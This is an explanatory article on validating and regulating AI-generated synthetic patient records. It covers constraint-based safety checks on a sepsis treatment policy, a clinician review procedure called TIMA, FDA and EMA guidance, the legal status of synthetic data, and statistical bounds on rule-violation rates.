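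The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Festor and colleagues expected a fall because the new reward includes penalties that the old one lacked. Ignoring discounting, an average of 0.32 penalised decisions per patient would lower the value by 9.5 points, which would account for the entire fall. The estimates therefore can't show whether the safer policy would save fewer lives. The researchers also didn't assess whether patients did better after decisions that met the study's definition of safe.

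### What the four scenarios leave out

Festor and colleagues list several hazards that a finished system should also cover, such as giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure, fluid in the lungs or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The scenarios catch only extreme cases. A patient who spends a whole day at a pressure of 58 without treatment never counts as unsafe, and neither does one at 110 who receives slightly less than the highest vasopressor level. None of the scenarios limits how fast a dose may change. A generated sepsis record would probably also include antibiotics and sedatives, which are not among the AI Clinician's treatment options.

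Some of the decisions counted as unsafe were probably deliberate. After certain brain haemorrhages, doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high. The data may also include dying patients whom staff chose not to treat for low blood pressure, although the researchers tried to exclude them.

Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict from the patient's condition when clinicians made these decisions. In scenario A, the unsafe decisions were associated with less organ failure and lower lactate, so clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the scenario needs another condition, such as raised lactate, which the researchers could not have identified by counting violations alone.

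### A committee that turns errors into rules

For generators, Parise, Ceravolo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cardiologist Driving Synthetic AI*, describe a review procedure called TIMA (Team-Implementation Multidisciplinary Approach). A cardiologist plays the central role in a committee whose other members depend on the disease. For heart failure, these might be a specialist nurse and a clinical pharmacologist. The committee takes no part in the technical development, so that modelling goals don't influence its judgement. The procedure goes like this:

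1. The generator learns from real records and writes a first synthetic dataset.
2. The committee reads records from it and flags contradictions, such as implausible combinations of drugs.
3. Clinicians and programmers turn these findings into rules that the generator has to follow in the next training cycle.
4. The team compares the new dataset's distributions and correlations with those of the real data, using thresholds set in advance.
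5. Clinicians judge a mixture of real and synthetic cases without knowing which are which. The suggested size is 100 to 200 of each. A larger sample, for example 1,000 synthetic records, goes through a check for internal contradictions.

One example rule forbids intubated patients outside intensive care, and another requires a reason, such as atrial fibrillation, for every anticoagulant. A third bars non-selective beta-blockers, which can narrow the airways, for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Guidelines discourage giving these patients such drugs, but some real patients receive them, and a binding rule would remove those cases from the synthetic data. Parise and colleagues acknowledge that expert supervision could produce idealised patients. Labelling such cases as exceptions, as with planned overdoses, would avoid this.

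Parise and colleagues propose TIMA but report no quantitative results, and they present their two examples, on atrial fibrillation and infected heart valves, as illustrations. They write that measures of data quality consistently improve under TIMA, but also that their graphs only illustrate the method. They leave the choice of generator open, so the paper provides no evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

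In one reported result from a separate application, blinded experts accepted nearly 100% of synthetic cases as authentic. A reader would need to know how many real cases the experts accepted to interpret this, since a reviewer who calls every case authentic would also accept 100% of the synthetic ones.

The number of records a committee reviews limits which errors it can find. If 1% of records contain an error that no rule covers, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If reviewers recognise only half of such errors, their chance of finding at least one in 100 records drops to 39%. Clinicians are likely to notice a strange combination of drugs, but few would add up every paracetamol entry over a rolling 24 hours, which a program can do easily. A new rule can change other parts of the output, so the committee has to review new records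 after each training cycle.

### Recommendations from the FDA and EMA

Regulators have published more about AI in general than about synthetic patients. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten principles, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under these principles, developers define what the AI is for and match testing and oversight to the risk. They document where data came from and how they processed it, in enough detail for others to trace and verify. They also protect sensitive data, test the complete system together with the people who work with it, and re-evaluate it on a schedule.

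The principles do not mention synthetic data, and they are not law. The FDA says on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* that developers "can consider" them.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It was still a draft in mid-2026, and the FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mean recommended, not required. The agency suggests seven steps: define the question, define the AI's role in answering it, assess the risk, plan how to establish that the output is credible, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

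The risk depends on how much the AI contributes to the answer and how serious a wrong answer would be. If a sponsor uses a generator to produce a trial's entire control group, both factors are high, so the FDA would probably expect thorough testing. If the trial also has real control patients, the synthetic ones contribute less and the risk falls. The guidance may not cover using the same generator only to test reporting software, because it excludes internal work that doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study.

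### Binding law and the status of synthetic data

Sponsors who use AI must still comply with existing law. For clinical trials, the FDA cites the US statute on drug approval and the regulations on informed consent, ethics review and investigational drugs. Regulators also enforce manufacturing law when AI writes the required documents. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reports that the agency sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications, procedures and control records. Company representatives allegedly said they were unaware of a requirement because the AI hadn't flagged it.

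In September 2026, the FDA issued a rule that includes computer models among the nonclinical studies that can support a drug, alongside animal and laboratory tests (National Law Review, *Beyond Animal Testing*, 2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it. It concerns evidence gathered outside human trials, so it does not settle whether synthetic patients can replace real ones in a trial.

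In the EU, most uses of AI in developing medicines fall outside the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). Data protection law may still apply to synthetic records. The PHG Foundation, a British health-policy think tank, describes doubts among developers and regulators about how far such records remain personal data when the generator was trained on real patients' data (*Synthetic data in health-related research*).

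The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, has worked with the same think tank on synthetic data. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (2025) covers tables of synthetic data, including data from simulations, that manufacturers use to train, tune or test medical AI. Such data is similar to what the generators described earlier produce. The report's considerations complement existing guidance but add no legal duties. Because the report concerns medical devices, it does not cover how drug companies should use synthetic patients in trials.

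As of October 2026, no guideline covers that use, according to specialists quoted in Alliancy's *Données synthétiques en santé, les “patients virtuels” doivent d'abord prouver leur fiabilité*. They describe AI-generated control groups as pilot projects in Europe and the United States. Frédérique Lemaux-Duvillier, of the clinical research company Biotrial, says the ten principles are too general for someone writing a trial protocol and advises companies to consult the regulator from the first day.

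More guidance may follow. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting list a mandate to develop further AI guidance, and Becaris Publishing reports that the same group of EU regulators plans to assess synthetic data for future pilots and regulatory use. In the United States, turnover among senior FDA officials has made the timing uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

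### Contents of a compliance file

None of these documents sets out a compliance file for a generator of patient records. The file below combines the regulators' general recommendations with problems found in the experiments. Items marked "Inferred" follow from the experiments, not from a regulator's document.

| Item | What to record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | what the records are for, and uses they do not suit | recommended by the FDA and EMA |
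| Versioned rules | the wording, source and date of each rule, planned exceptions, and the generator version it applied to | the FDA recommends tracking software versions; a separate record of rules is inferred |
| Violation rates | the count, unit, denominator and confidence interval, with the same rate in the real data | the FDA recommends confidence intervals; the rest is inferred |
| Unseen groups | violation rates for patient groups or hospitals left out of training | the FDA recommends independent test data; leaving out whole patient groups is inferred |
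| Corrections and rejections | each changed or discarded record, the rule responsible and the patient group | the FDA and EMA recommend traceable processing; this log is inferred |
| Privacy test | the success rate of attacks, and distances from training records and from real records left out of training | data protection law is binding where it applies; the choice of test is inferred |

Rule versions matter because a violation rate can rise when only the rules have changed. Suppose 0.2% of records break at least one of 40 rules in the first training cycle, and 0.5% break at least one of 55 rules in the second. The generator may have become worse, or the 15 new rules may have caught errors it was already making. Checking the first cycle's records against all 55 rules would show which explanation is right.

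Users can check the log of corrections and rejections to see whether filtering has shrunk some patient groups. The log needs its own protection if a rejected record exactly copies a real patient's record.

A single distance measure is not enough to establish privacy. The mathematician Stéphanie Allassonnière, quoted by Alliancy, wants the distance between the synthetic and original populations to be small, but not so small that the generator reproduces real data. The French data protection authority, the Cnil, examines both the anonymisation method and its result, so a file submitted in France should document both.

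### Zero violations in 3,000 records

Finding no violations in a sample doesn't prove that the generator never produces them. Let p be the true share of records with a violation and n the number of independent records checked. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

For 3,000 clean records, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. A generator with that rate would still produce 3,000 clean records about one time in twenty, and would average 100 faulty records in a dataset of 100,000. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.12%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean records.

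If a program can check the rule, it can check every record in a finished dataset, so there is no need to estimate the fault rate. The bound is useful for records that the generator has not yet written, and for faults that only a clinician can recognise. Reading 3,000 records at two minutes each takes 100 hours. If a committee reads 200 synthetic cases, as TIMA suggests, and finds no faults, the bound is 1.5%, even assuming that the committee missed none.

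The records must also be independent. If a patient's doses tend to be all correct or all incorrect, 3,000 doses from 100 generated patients provide fewer than 3,000 independent observations. In the worst case, they provide only 100, and the bound rises to about 3%.

A low overall bound can also hide a high violation rate in a small group. If 1% of patients have severe kidney disease, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Finding no violations among those 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the group's violation rate. To reach 0.1%, the team would have to generate and check 3,000 patients with severe kidney disease. Retraining produces a new generator, so the team needs a new sample each time it retrains.
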